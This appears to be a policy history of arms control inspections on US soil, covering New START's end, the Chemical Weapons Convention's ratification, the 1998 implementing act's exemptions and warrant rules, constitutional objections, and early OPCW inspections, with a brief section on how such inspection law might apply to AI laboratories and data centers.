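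Figures for the cost of hosting inspectors are scattered. The Soviet Union paid for its inspectors' housing, and the American side paid for the portal road and the contractor's expenses in San Diego. Companies probably worried most about things that never happened, such as a diplomatic incident on the factory floor.

### Why Washington could accept these inspections

The United States let Soviet officers live in a Utah suburb for thirteen years and showed Russian teams its nuclear missiles more than 160 times, so it was not opposed to foreign inspectors on principle. The terms of the inspections explain much of its willingness to accept them.

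Moscow had to open its own sites on the same terms, and for much of this period it had more that Washington wanted to see. American officials could also respond quickly to bad treatment. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Rose Gottemoeller, then the State Department's acting arms control chief, told reporters in 2012 that when the Russians declared an inspection, the Americans would declare one of their own within a day or so.

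The inspectors' questions could usually be answered with a number or a yes or no. They measured a rocket stage or counted the shapes under a set of covers, and an escort could tell when they had finished. A search for undeclared work at a chemical plant has no such clear end. The host also knew who was coming, because each side gave the other lists of its inspectors in advance and could object to individuals.

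Most of the sites belonged to the armed forces or to companies that worked for them. A firm that depends on Pentagon contracts has good reason to cooperate when the Pentagon asks, especially if the Pentagon also pays for the inspection. A civilian firm, such as an ink factory that sells mostly to printers, would have much less to gain. Inspectors did visit civilian chemical sites under the Wyoming agreement, but the two governments had agreed to those visits as an experiment, and they never led to a permanent right to inspect the industry.

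Nearly all these conditions were present in every agreement, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered. Open Skies is the closest to a test, because its flights could pass over any factory or ranch in the country, with no list of permitted sites. The United States left it in November 2020, while Russia was still a member. The formal American complaint was that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad, its territory on the Baltic, and near its border with Georgia. Washington did not object to the flights over private land. This suggests that reciprocity mattered most, at least in what American officials were prepared to say in public.

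### The end of New START

The United States and Russia agreed to suspend New START inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic. They had been discussing how to resume them when Russia prohibited inspections of its own sites in August 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*.

Moscow said American sanctions had made compliance too difficult, according to JURIST's *Russia not resuming New START inspections despite renewed US treaty violation claims* (2023). It argued that its inspectors no longer had the same access to the United States that American inspectors had to Russia. The State Department replied that nothing prevented Russian inspectors from traveling, The Washington Times (2023) reported, and on January 31, 2023, it formally found Russia in noncompliance. Three weeks later Russia announced that it was suspending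 the treaty. According to a State Department statement quoted in The Washington Times, Russia turned back an American team in August 2022 but had not given notice of an inspection of its own since 2020. If so, Russia never tested whether the United States would let its inspectors in, which strongly supports the American account.

On June 1, 2023, about ten months after Russia refused inspections on its territory, the United States barred Russian inspections on American soil outright. It revoked the visas of inspectors and aircrews, refused pending visa applications and stopped clearing inspection flights. By the end of 2024 Russia had still not resumed inspections, according to the State Department (2025).

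In September 2025 Russia proposed that both countries keep to New START's numerical limits for a year after the treaty ended. Washington did not reply, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. According to *Садитесь, тройка!*, an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the United States did not want to limit its arsenal while China was expanding its own. Two days after the expiry, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months in their podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*. Kommersant, however, wrote that the expiry left the two countries with no arms control treaty, no unspoken understanding and no negotiations on a new treaty.

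President Trump has said he wants a new agreement that includes China. On November 19, 2026, he met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, where the three promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but announced no concrete agreement, as Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that they start with two measures that would not bring inspectors to American bases: advance notice of missile launches and a Chinese crisis center like the ones in Washington and Moscow.

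## 1992 to 1998: The Chemical Weapons Convention and its three American exemptions

Most Soviet and Russian inspectors in the United States visited sites that Washington had listed, and American inspectors had matching rights in their countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which negotiators in Geneva finished in September 1992, offered neither safeguard. It opened private chemical plants to an international inspectorate and allowed challenge inspections of places that no government had listed. The United States had originally demanded much of this. Over the next six years it signed the Convention, ratified it and then passed a law that exempted American sites from parts of it.

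### Thirty-one votes in twelve hours

Under the American draft of 1984, inspectors could have set out only if a five-member panel approved. Under the Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. The Council has 41 members, so an accused government needs 31 votes to block an inspection. Abstaining or failing to decide in time has the same effect as voting to let the inspection proceed.

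The host can then use managed access to protect unrelated secrets, but it may not turn the team away.

### The ratification fight

President Clinton sent the Convention to the Senate in November 1993, ten months after the United States signed it. In *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a Congressional Research Service briefing, Bowman (2002) counts 13 hearings over three Congresses. The Senate agreed to take up the treaty in mid-September 1996, but its supporters postponed consideration because they were not sure they had the votes.

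The Heritage Foundation published two papers against the treaty, both titled *The Chemical Weapons Convention: A Bad Deal for America*. Spring (1996) complained that the treaty treated all nations alike and so ignored "America's special role in global security". He objected that Costa Rica, which had only a small constabulary, would have the same rights and duties as a superpower whose troops were far more likely to face poison gas. He preferred the model of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which treats five nuclear powers differently from everyone else. Rebarber (1994) wrote that a chemical treaty on that model would let the United States keep a stockpile and would "exempt the U.S. from intrusive inspections by international bureaucrats".

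Both papers also argued that the inspections would fail to catch cheaters. Spring quoted James Woolsey, who as Director of Central Intelligence had told senators in 1994 that he could not state "that we have high confidence in our ability to detect noncompliance", especially on a small scale. Spring added that Russia and China could veto any punishment in the United Nations Security Council.

The complaint that inspections were too weak is hard to reconcile with the complaint that they were too intrusive. Giving inspectors enough access to find a small hidden program in Russia would mean giving them the same access in Ohio. Opponents could reply that a determined cheater will fool any inspector, so honest countries would bear the burden for nothing. That is a coherent reason to reject the treaty, but not a reason to think weaker inspections at home would improve it. Rebarber also exaggerated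 the burden when he warned that the OPCW would have "unimpeded access" to American plants, since his own paper describes how a host could use managed access during a challenge inspection.

The leading Senate opponents of the convention included Jesse Helms of North Carolina, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, and Jon Kyl of Arizona. Helms submitted the resolution of ratification on April 17, 1997, according to the Congressional Record's *Senate Executive Resolution 75* (1997). It contained 33 conditions, of which the White House accepted 28. Four of the other five would have kept the United States out until Russia had ratified, until several hostile states had joined, until other members agreed to change the clauses on sharing chemical defenses and technology, and until the President could certify high confidence in detecting violations. The fifth would have barred inspectors who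 came from certain countries, including state sponsors of terrorism. The Senate struck all five in separate roll-call votes.

During the April debate, one senator said that taxpayers deserved a treaty that "unquestionably and unambiguously advances our national security", according to the Congressional Record. Supporters thought no treaty could meet that standard. Senator Dianne Feinstein of California conceded a month later that no arms control agreement is completely verifiable, but argued that the United States would learn far more about other countries' chemical weapons with the Convention than without it. Congress had already ordered the destruction of the American stockpile, so the United States had good reason to want other countries to give up their weapons too. Smithson pointed out in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, that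 the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the inspection rules. The treaty would come into force on April 29 whether or not the United States joined.

The Senate approved the resolution on April 24 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, called it "of unusual breadth and scope" and promised to carry out its conditions without giving up his constitutional authority over diplomacy and treaty implementation.

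Many of the 28 conditions concerned money, intelligence sharing or the Senate's own powers, but two directly affected what inspectors could do in the United States. Condition 18 dealt with laboratory samples. The President certified to Congress, in a statement printed in *House Document 105-77*, that "no sample collected in the United States pursuant to the Convention" would go to a foreign laboratory for analysis. The other condition, in Bowman's summary, required a "criminal search warrant for challenge inspections and administrative search warrant for routine inspections" where an owner withheld consent.

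### Where the power to refuse came from

None of the 28 conditions in the Senate's resolution lets the President refuse an inspection. The power to refuse one on national-security grounds appears only in section 307 of the implementing legislation, which became law 18 months after the Senate voted on the treaty. It is easily mistaken for one of the conditions because it is usually discussed together with the ban on exporting samples, which appears in both the resolution and the legislation.

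The Senate Judiciary Committee held a hearing on the Clinton administration's bill, S. 610, on May 13, 1997, and then replaced the whole text. Bowman writes that the committee added the disputed provisions at this stage. On May 23, just before the Memorial Day recess, the full Senate passed the committee's version by voice vote.

The record of that day's debate, *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997* (Congressional Record, 1997), does not show who wrote section 307. Senator Hatch, who chaired the committee and had worried about Soviet spies in Utah nine years earlier, explained how the bill protected Americans. He mentioned compensation for lost property, search warrants and penalties for leaking business secrets, but not the President's new power to refuse inspections. Only Joseph Biden, then the senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee, discussed that power,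 and he opposed it.

Hatch thanked Kyl, Biden and two other senators for their help with the bill, as well as Marshall Billingslea, an aide to Helms. Opponents of the treaty were thus involved in drafting the law that would put it into effect. They may have written section 307, though nothing in the debate proves it. Executive branch officials were involved too. Patrick Leahy, the committee's senior Democrat, thanked staff from the White House, the Pentagon and three other agencies for working with senators late into the night, and Hatch said the bill had been negotiated with the administration.

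Tucker writes that the Clinton administration accepted the legislation as part of a deal to get the treaty ratified. That fits this chronology imperfectly, because the Senate had already approved the treaty by the time the committee rewrote the bill. The administration may have promised beforehand to accept whatever the critics wrote into the law. But Biden had spent months negotiating the resolution of ratification, and his objections in May suggest that he had not conceded the point in April.

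The critics still had leverage after the ratification vote. The United States had joined the Convention but had no law to carry it out, and Leahy recalled the administration saying it was imperative to pass one as quickly as possible. The Senate took up the bill by unanimous consent, so a single senator could have delayed it by objecting. Biden voted for the compromise in committee and supported it on the floor, hoping to change the parts he disliked before the bill became law.

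He never got the chance, because the House and Senate didn't hold a conference, where members of both chambers normally settle the differences between their versions of a bill. Instead, the House copied the Senate's language into a bill on sanctions against those who helped Iran build missiles, and passed it in November 1997. The Senate passed the combined bill in May 1998, but Clinton vetoed it in June because of the sanctions. In October the House put the same language into a huge appropriations act needed to fund the government, and Clinton signed it.

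The wording of section 307 did not change between May 1997 and October 1998. Congress seems to have done little editing, since one clause of the 1998 law still refers to the "Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997". Neither chamber appears to have held a separate floor vote on whether to let the President refuse inspectors.

The clause is section 307 of the law as enacted, which the Bureau of Industry and Security publishes as *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* (1998). Biden called it section 401, and Bowman calls it section 237, probably after its place in the vetoed Iran bill.

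### What each exemption does

| Exemption | Section of the 1998 act | Also a Senate condition? | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The President may refuse an inspection | 307 | No | When the President decides to use it |
| No sample may go to a laboratory abroad | 304(f)(1) | Yes, Condition 18 | Always |
| Weak mixtures and some waste need no declaration | 402 and 403 | No | Always |

**Presidential refusal.** Section 307 lets the President refuse inspection of "any facility in the United States", including a routine visit to the hypothetical ink factory as well as an inspection of an Army depot. Many accounts, including those by Bowman and Smithson, describe it as a power to block challenge inspections, where it would matter most, but the text doesn't limit it to those. There is a weak argument for the narrower reading, because the section refers to denying a "request" to inspect, the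 word the Convention uses for challenge inspections. However, the act's rules on warrants also use "requested inspection" for routine visits.

The President needs to determine only that an inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United States". The section does not define those interests or require an explanation. Section 309 of the act requires the President to report to Congress each year on inspections, including how many inspectors the United States has barred and cases in which other countries have disrupted or delayed inspections. It does not require the report to cover inspections that the President has refused at home.

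**Samples.** Inspectors bring their own instruments and can usually test a sample on the spot. Smithson expected them to request outside analysis only rarely, but thought the result could then be crucial in deciding whether a country had cheated. Under section 304(f)(1), inspectors can still take samples and use laboratories within the United States, but they cannot send samples to laboratories abroad. If another country accused the United States of making nerve agent, foreign governments might reasonably doubt a negative result from a laboratory on American soil.

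The purpose was to protect trade secrets, because a chemist who tests a sample for traces of mustard gas may also learn what else is in it. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico hoped technology would remove the problem. He told the Senate that Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory in his state, had developed a way to identify a known chemical agent inside a closed container from its acoustic signature, without chemical analysis.

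**Declarations.** Section 402 exempts a mixture from declaration and routine inspection if it contains less than 10 percent of a Schedule 2 chemical or less than 80 percent of a Schedule 3 chemical. A competitor of the ink factory that bought 500 tonnes a year of a solvent blend containing 9 percent thiodiglycol would handle 45 tonnes of the chemical a year, more than the ink factory's 40, but would not have to declare any of it. A blend that is 79 percent phosphorus trichloride, a Schedule 3 chemical used in making nerve agents, is also exempt.

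The Convention allows exemptions for low concentrations and leaves its members to agree on what counts as low. Congress set its own limits before they had agreed. Its 10 percent limit for Schedule 2 chemicals is arguably low, but it also exempted some chemicals at concentrations as high as 79 percent, which is not low in the usual sense of the word.

Section 403 exempts carbon-based chemicals on none of the three schedules, provided they are by-products that a factory discards as waste. It was meant to spare paper mills the expense of monitoring their waste streams. Biden found this concern understandable but thought the exemption was too broad. He said the waste itself was harmless, but checking it was one of the easiest and least intrusive ways to see whether a plant deserved a closer look. Without that check, a more intrusive inspection might be the only way to settle a suspicion.

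The three exemptions limit inspections more together than they appear to separately. Sections 402 and 403 exempt plants only from declarations and routine inspections, so those plants remain open to challenge inspections. But the President can refuse a challenge inspection under section 307, and if he allows one, any samples must stay in the United States.

### Whether section 307 conflicts with the treaty

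If the rented warehouse across town from the ink factory also housed a secret Navy sonar project, and another government suspected mustard gas there, the Convention would let the United States shroud the sonar, keep inspectors out of some rooms and restrict their chemical tests to mustard gas and related substances. The United States would still have to let the inspectors in and try to satisfy them by other means. Under section 307, however, the President could refuse the whole inspection without a vote of the Executive Council, and the accusing government would have no way to settle its suspicion.

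Bowman reports that critics thought denying an inspection could put the United States in noncompliance. Biden said that the United States had agreed to certain inspections less than a month before and that, with few exceptions, a refusal would violate the treaty.

A President who invoked section 307 to refuse a valid challenge inspection would nevertheless be acting lawfully under American law. When a treaty and a later statute conflict, American courts follow the statute, and the 1998 act came after ratification. The refusal would still breach the convention, because under international law a state cannot use its own legislation as an excuse for breaking a treaty.

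Section 307 is hard to reconcile with the Convention. A government lawyer might argue that it lets the President refuse an inspection only when the Convention would allow it, for example if the request had nothing to do with chemical weapons. American courts prefer to read statutes in ways that respect the country's treaties, and the section begins with the words "Consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons". But this reading would make the section nearly redundant, since the Executive Council can already stop such requests. The opening words also refer to the treaty's objective and not to its obligations, so a President could sincerely believe in eliminating chemical weapons and still break the rule on admitting inspectors.

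The ban on exporting samples attracts less attention than the President's power to refuse inspections, but it is more likely to cause an actual violation. Under Section 307 the President "may" refuse an inspection, so that power causes no violation unless a President uses it. The export ban gives the President no choice. If inspectors exercised their right to have an American sample analyzed in a foreign laboratory, the government would have to refuse.

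The Convention's ban on reservations to its articles may also explain why Congress put the refusal in a statute. Because of the ban, the Senate could not have ratified Article IX while formally excluding the duty to admit inspectors. Senators resented this and added a condition urging American negotiators not to accept such bans in future treaties. An ordinary law was not a reservation and needed no other country's agreement, but it gave the President much the same freedom.

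The penalty for a refusal would probably be political. The OPCW's members could suspend some of a violator's privileges or refer the case to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Spring had complained that Russia and China could escape punishment this way, but the United States could too.

### A power kept in reserve

The best defense of section 307 is that no President seems to have invoked it, as far as the public record shows, and that it exists for an extreme case. A government might run a site so secret that even a visit to its fence would reveal too much, and managed access would be of little help there.

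According to the UKNA guide, no country had requested a challenge inspection anywhere by 2016, so until then, at least, no President had used the power to refuse one. No one knows how a future President would respond if Iran or China asked to inspect a sensitive laboratory.

Biden argued that Section 307 would do harm even if no President ever used it, because "the mere inclusion of this provision" would encourage other countries to refuse inspections on the same ground. He expected China to seize on the precedent. In 2001 Tucker made a similar argument about Iran and reported that India and Russia had already taken steps to copy the American exemptions. A government hiding nerve gas would want to keep inspectors out anyway, but Section 307 would give it a respectable excuse, and other members might find it awkward to punish a country for claiming a right that the United States had given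 itself.

This weakens the main American tool for dealing with governments suspected of cheating. Helms and his allies had said that the Convention would not catch such governments, and Congress then gave all of them an argument for refusing inspections. The drafters may have judged that protecting secrets at American sites mattered more than anything a challenge inspection would find in Iran or China. If so, nobody defended that judgment in the Senate debate of May 1997.

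Tucker doubted that conservatives in Congress would agree to repeal all three exemptions. He suggested that President George W. Bush could instead promise not to invoke section 307 while he was in office. The United States could then have requested a challenge inspection without the other country claiming the same right to refuse. The promise would have required no vote in Congress, but it would not have bound Bush's successor.

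## Whether the Constitution lets foreign inspectors enter private property

If George W. Bush had promised not to invoke section 307, he would have given up only the government's own power to keep inspectors out. The owner of a private plant has separate constitutional rights that neither a President nor a treaty can set aside. In Reid v. Covert (1957), which overturned the military convictions of two women who had killed their servicemen husbands, Justice Hugo Black wrote that no agreement with a foreign country frees Congress or the President from the Constitution's limits.

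Critics of the Chemical Weapons Convention argued in the 1990s that its inspections would allow unreasonable searches, give federal power to foreigners and expose trade secrets without compensation. Such arguments had rarely succeeded. John Yoo's *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (1998) quotes another scholar's remark that the Supreme Court had never held a treaty provision unconstitutional. Yoo, a Berkeley law professor who later worked in George W. Bush's Justice Department, still thought parts of the Convention were constitutionally suspect.

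### Searches without suspicion

The Fourth Amendment lets judges issue warrants only on probable cause. In a criminal case, that means enough evidence to reasonably expect that the police will find proof of a crime in the place they want to search. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons could rarely meet this standard for a routine inspection, because it usually has no reason to suspect the plant it has picked.

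The Supreme Court had already considered a similar problem, in a case that began at an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. In September 1975 a federal workplace safety inspector asked to see the employees' work area. Bill Barlow, the general manager, asked whether anyone had complained about his company. Nobody had, and the inspector had no warrant, so Barlow turned him away. The safety statute allowed inspections without a warrant, but in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) the Court held, by five votes to three, that such inspections violated the Constitution. The majority recalled that colonial merchants had hated the general warrants that let customs officers search wherever they liked.

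The Court also made the necessary warrant easy to get. It said that "probable cause in the criminal law sense is not required" for an administrative search. An agency can instead show that it chose the business under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as how many people work in each industry in an area. The judge checks that the inspector hasn't singled out the business arbitrarily, and the warrant tells the owner what the inspector may look at.

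The Court has made an exception for closely regulated industries, such as liquor and firearms sales. Anyone who enters one knows to expect inspectors and cannot insist on a warrant. If chemical plants belonged in this category, Congress could have let the OPCW inspect them without a warrant. A government arms control lawyer, writing under the pseudonym John Adams, doubted this in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Legal and Juridical Observations* (1996), an article for the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers. He pointed out that even the Environmental Protection Agency needed a warrant when a chemical plant refused entry. He also questioned whether all of American industry could be called closely regulated, since a challenge inspection could take place almost anywhere.

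The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) made his doubts look stronger. Los Angeles had let police demand to see a hotel's guest register and immediately arrest an owner who refused. The Court struck this down by five votes to four because the owner had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before facing a penalty. It counted only four closely regulated industries in its past cases: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. Hotels did not qualify because nothing inherent in running one posed "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Little wrote in *Opinion analysis*, an article for the legal website SCOTUSblog, that the decision appeared to narrow the exception.

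Yoo cites a congressional estimate that more than 10,000 American sites could face inspection under the Convention, many of them making ordinary organic chemicals. It would be hard to fit them all into a category that has included four industries, even though making nerve agent ingredients is riskier than renting out rooms.

### An owner who refuses

Congress took the safer course and required warrants. Section 305 of the 1998 act (section 6725 in the US Code's *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation* chapter) first requires the government to ask for consent. The owner "may withhold consent for any reason or no reason". Section 102 also forbids the government to make a contract or any other benefit conditional on a company waiving its constitutional rights for the Convention's sake.

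If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government must get an administrative search warrant from a federal judge. The judge "shall promptly issue a warrant" once officials swear to a list of facts, including that the plant has to file declarations and that the OPCW selected it under the treaty's procedures. For a plant that handles Schedule 3 chemicals, they must show that the OPCW chose it at random, weighted by geography and by what the plant had declared. The government doesn't have to suspect the company of wrongdoing. These rules closely resemble the neutral plan described in the Barlow's decision.

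If the owner refuses a challenge inspection, the government must meet a much stricter requirement and obtain "a criminal search warrant based upon probable cause". It has to give the judge the accusing country's evidence or reasons, along with any other evidence that someone has violated the act.

The difference matters most when the treaty's deadlines are running. The table shows what happens at the hypothetical ink factory and the warehouse across town if both owners refuse entry and everyone uses all the time allowed.

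| Hours after the OPCW notifies Washington | Routine visit to the ink factory | Challenge inspection of the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Government learns of the visit | Government learns of the inspection |
| 6 | Owner receives written notice | Government may choose when to tell the owner |
| 10 | Owner's four hours to consent run out, and officials go to a judge | Officials can begin gathering evidence for a judge |
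| 12 | Officials seek the warrant | Inspectors land in the United States |
| 48 | Inspectors reach the factory | Inspectors are still waiting for access |
| 120 | Inspection is under way, with a limit of 96 hours | Treaty deadline for letting inspectors inside |

At the ink factory, officials have 38 hours between the owner's refusal and the inspectors' arrival to get a warrant. The judge normally hears only the government's side, and the affidavit mostly requires facts the government already has. Once the judge signs the warrant, section 306 makes it unlawful for the owner to keep refusing entry. By refusing, the owner gains a short delay at most, along with a warrant that states which areas and records the inspectors may examine.

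At the warehouse, officials have up to five days, but getting a warrant would be much harder. The accusing government may not want to reveal its sources, and American officials may believe the accusation is false, in which case they would have to present evidence of a crime they didn't think had happened. The more innocent the owner looked, the harder it would be to get a warrant, and refusing entry without one would look like a cover-up abroad. The inspectors' samples from the boundary might help, because a trace of mustard gas could supply the probable cause that was missing when they landed.

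The Constitution may not require so much. Under the Barlow's decision, an agency can base an administrative warrant on specific evidence of a violation, and the Court didn't say that this evidence must meet the criminal standard. But a challenge inspection targets one site because somebody suspects it of making chemical weapons, which looks a lot like a police search. The act also requires an FBI agent to accompany nearly every inspection, including routine ones.

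The answer also affects whether the United States would be complying with the treaty. If the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant and a judge refused to issue one, the government could cite the Convention's allowance for constitutional duties on searches. Its excuse would be weaker if the criminal standard came only from the Senate's condition and the 1998 act.

### Federal power in foreign hands

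Yoo objected mainly to the inspectors themselves, and a warrant would not obviously resolve that objection. The Constitution's Appointments Clause sets out how federal officers are chosen, with the President nominating the senior ones and the Senate confirming them. In Buckley v. Valeo (1976), the Supreme Court held that the clause covers anyone "exercising significant authority pursuant to the laws of the United States".

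Yoo argued that OPCW inspectors fit this description. Their power to search comes from federal law, which requires owners to admit them and punishes anyone who obstructs them. Their colleagues in The Hague decide which plant to visit, and the inspectors decide which rooms and records to examine. Yet no President appointed them or can dismiss them, so voters would have nobody to punish at the next election if the inspectors abused American companies.

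The Justice Department replied to this argument at a Senate hearing in 1996. According to Yoo, the department said the clause applies only to people who already hold a position in the federal government, which international inspectors do not. Yoo thought this would make the clause trivial to evade. Under that reading, he wrote, Congress could have private citizens do an officer's work and even hand military trials to the American Bar Association. He also dismissed the old cases the department cited, saying two of them involved people with only minor or advisory duties.

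In Lucia v. SEC (2018), the Supreme Court relied on one of those cases, United States v. Germaine (1879), for the rule that an officer must hold a continuing position established by law. OPCW inspectors work for an international organization, so the rule seems to support the Justice Department's position. But Lucia was about judges inside an American agency, and the Court had no reason to consider foreign inspectors.

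Yoo also considered the objection that state officials have enforced federal law since the early republic without federal appointments. He replied that these officials use powers their states gave them and answer to those states' voters. The distinction is fair, and it makes international inspectors seem more unusual than the Justice Department suggested.

Yoo was writing before the act passed, and mainly about a House bill that required no warrants for routine visits. He suggested that Congress could fix the problem by relying on owners' consent and separating the searches from the government's power to compel. Adams thought that a mandatory warrant from an American judge might be enough. Under the final act, the State Department must authorize every inspection, and a judge must approve entry if the owner objects. Section 307 puts the act in conflict with the treaty, but it also makes the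 act easier to defend under the Constitution, because a President who can refuse any inspection is not subject to the OPCW's control.

Even if a court accepted all of Yoo's reasoning, it could still object that foreigners choose the plant and carry out the search. It would probably have to decide whether the inspectors exercise federal power themselves or only accompany Americans who do. No court seems to have ruled on this, perhaps because a case would arise only if an owner refused entry and then challenged the warrant.

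### Paying for a lost secret

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and trade secrets can count as property. Yoo worried that a company would have no remedy if an inspector stole its trade secrets, because the inspector would have immunity and would not be a federal employee. Adams complained that the 1996 bill ignored the cost to the government.

Congress addressed this in section 103, whose text is on the Bureau of Industry and Security website. The section treats the inspectors' actions as though the United States had taken them for a public purpose, and it bars the government from claiming immunity when a company sues.

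Suppose a competitor in another country starts selling the ink factory's best product some months after an inspection. The company must notify the State Department a year before its case can go ahead in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government. Meanwhile, the department must seek redress through diplomacy. The company must then produce enough evidence to suggest that an inspector disclosed the recipe, and the court may take into account that the technology has turned up elsewhere. If the company does this, the government must disprove the claim, which could be very hard because the people who know what happened may be in The Hague or working for the competitor.

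The government can try to recover its losses from those responsible. An inspector whose actions made the United States liable faces at least ten years of sanctions, including a block on transactions in any property he has under American jurisdiction. A foreign government that knowingly helped him leak American business secrets faces at least five, though the President can waive these for national security. The United States must also refuse visas to an inspector who leaked the secrets willfully and to his spouse and minor children. These penalties might discourage leaks, but they might also make honest inspectors nervous about asking for confidential business information.

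### What the Supreme Court decided in Bond

The best-known case under the 1998 act was a criminal prosecution, not a dispute over inspections. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her best friend was pregnant by Bond's husband. Rosenkranz, a Georgetown law professor, recounts that Bond spread chemicals on the friend's doorknob, car door and mailbox. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the act's ban on using chemical weapons, although her conduct was already a crime under state law.

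Her lawyers asked whether Congress could use a treaty to punish local crimes that it otherwise had no power to punish. In Missouri v. Holland (1920), the Supreme Court had ruled that a law carrying out a treaty on migratory birds did not invade the rights of the states. Critics wanted the Court to overrule or limit that decision.

In Bond v. United States (2014), all nine justices agreed to overturn the conviction, but six avoided the constitutional question by holding that Congress had not clearly said it meant the act to cover a purely local assault. Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito would have put constitutional limits on what the government can do through treaties. Missouri v. Holland therefore remains the law, and Bond did not address the act's inspection provisions. Even a ruling for the critics would probably not have stopped inspections of commercial plants, because Congress can regulate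 interstate business without relying on a treaty.

Under current law, the Fourth Amendment requires a procedure and the Fifth requires payment, but neither bars foreign inspectors from entering a private plant. Only the appointments objection could bar them, and it weakens as American officials keep more control over each inspection.

### AI laboratories and data centers

No court appears to have decided whether AI laboratories or data centers are closely regulated. The Patel decision suggests they are not. Firms built these businesses before any comprehensive federal inspection scheme existed, so they can hardly have consented to one by entering the field. Like a hotel, a data center also rents space to customers whose activities are mostly harmless.

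Supporters of inspection could cite Donovan v. Dewey (1981), a case about mines. The U.S. Supreme Court held that laws allowing inspectors onto commercial property without a warrant do not necessarily violate the Fourth Amendment. It also rejected the idea that only a long history of regulation can justify such laws, and gave nuclear power as an example of a new industry that might be dangerous enough. Congress could try to put advanced AI in the same class, but it would first need a detailed system of regulation. It would also have to persuade judges that the work is inherently dangerous, which the Court has said hotels are not.

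Warrants on the 1998 model would avoid this dispute, but that act was written for fairly simple sites. Its inspections generally do not cover research data unless the Convention requires it, and an inspector at an AI laboratory might need exactly that data. One company may own a data center, another may operate it and hundreds more may use it as customers, and it is uncertain whose consent would be enough. For records such as training logs, an agency might need only a subpoena, which the Patel decision allows it to issue without probable cause as long as the company can object before facing a penalty.

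Permanent monitoring would be harder to authorize, because a warrant under the 1998 act must state when the inspection will start and finish. A device that continuously reports on a data center's chips has no end time.

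## 1997 to 2026: Chemical inspections in practice and the effect of the American example

The warrants and escorts provided for in the 1998 act were not used at chemical plants for the first eighteen months because the United States had not yet declared its chemical industry. It had declared its chemical weapons depots and destruction plants, so the OPCW began inspecting those sites in the summer of 1997.

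### Three years late

The industry declaration was due in the spring of 1997 but did not arrive until early May 2000. About half of the delay came from Congress, which did not pass the implementing act until October 1998. Federal agencies then argued over which of them would be in charge until President Clinton settled the matter by executive order in June 1999. That month, Smithson guessed that the regulations and paperwork would hold up the declaration until about April 29, 2000, the treaty's third anniversary.

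Until then, inspectors could visit industrial plants in Germany but not in the United States. Smithson reports that Italy, China, France and Germany threatened to stop inspections in their own countries until the American declaration came in. According to Tucker, the European states refused to accept any more inspections in 1999. Smithson finished her essay in mid-1999, so the refusals may have come after it. Either way, these governments were responding with a form of reciprocity that the treaty does not formally provide for, because their industries were being inspected while all of American industry stayed closed to inspectors for three years.

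Iran was also late with its declaration and, Tucker writes, was "only too happy to hide behind the U.S. example". The American delay probably didn't cause the Iranian one. By March 1999 more than 90 of the Convention's 120 or so members had filed an initial declaration, so a few dozen governments were behind, presumably for various reasons. But because of its own delay, Washington lost the standing to complain about Tehran, which it suspected of much more serious violations.

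Members must reimburse the OPCW for some of the cost of inspecting them, and in February 2001 the United States was also behind on these payments, owing nearly $1.7 million. That month José Bustani, the organization's Director-General, warned that a shortage of money might cut industry inspections from 140 a year to 25. The United States was not solely responsible for the shortage, since about two-thirds of the members had not paid their regular dues.

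### Adapters, tags and ton containers

The inspectors who came to American depots in 1997 expected tough but professional hosts, because the United States had been receiving Soviet and Russian teams for nine years. Smithson reconstructed the visits from interviews, many of them anonymous. On one early visit, the team had brought the wrong adapter for American sockets and could not run some of its electronics. The escorts would not lend an adapter or let the inspectors buy one at a nearby store, saying that neither would be approved equipment. Another time, officials turned back equipment because the name on the label of its sealing tape did not match the name on the approved list.

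Both sides later admitted mistakes, and the Americans became more helpful, even lending the inspectors some equipment. Two disputes about the stockpile lasted longer.

One dispute concerned tags, the tamperproof markers that inspectors attach to individual shells and bombs. Tags can mark munitions for sampling, to confirm that a shell labeled as mustard gas contains mustard gas, and help inspectors follow the inventory until its destruction. American officials assumed that inspectors would sample everything they tagged, which would be slow and expensive, and proposed a limit of two tags per storage bunker. The two sides settled on three. The Americans held to that limit even for bunkers containing munitions with two different agents, which Smithson thought needed at least six tags. Under the limit, one of the agents would get at most one tag, and inspectors would be relying on the paint on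 the outside of the shells. At Votkinsk, American inspectors had refused to accept external markings as proof of what a missile was.

In the other dispute, inspectors wanted to weigh the large steel containers in which the Army stored agent in bulk. Officials refused, citing health and safety, although industry routinely weighs the same type of container. Privately, they told Smithson's sources that weighing would show the American declaration to be inaccurate. It listed what the containers were supposed to hold, but the Army had not filled them all to the same level and some of the contents had evaporated. The inspectors had to estimate the contents with ultrasound, which can measure the level of a liquid but cannot detect whether someone has replaced half the nerve agent with water.

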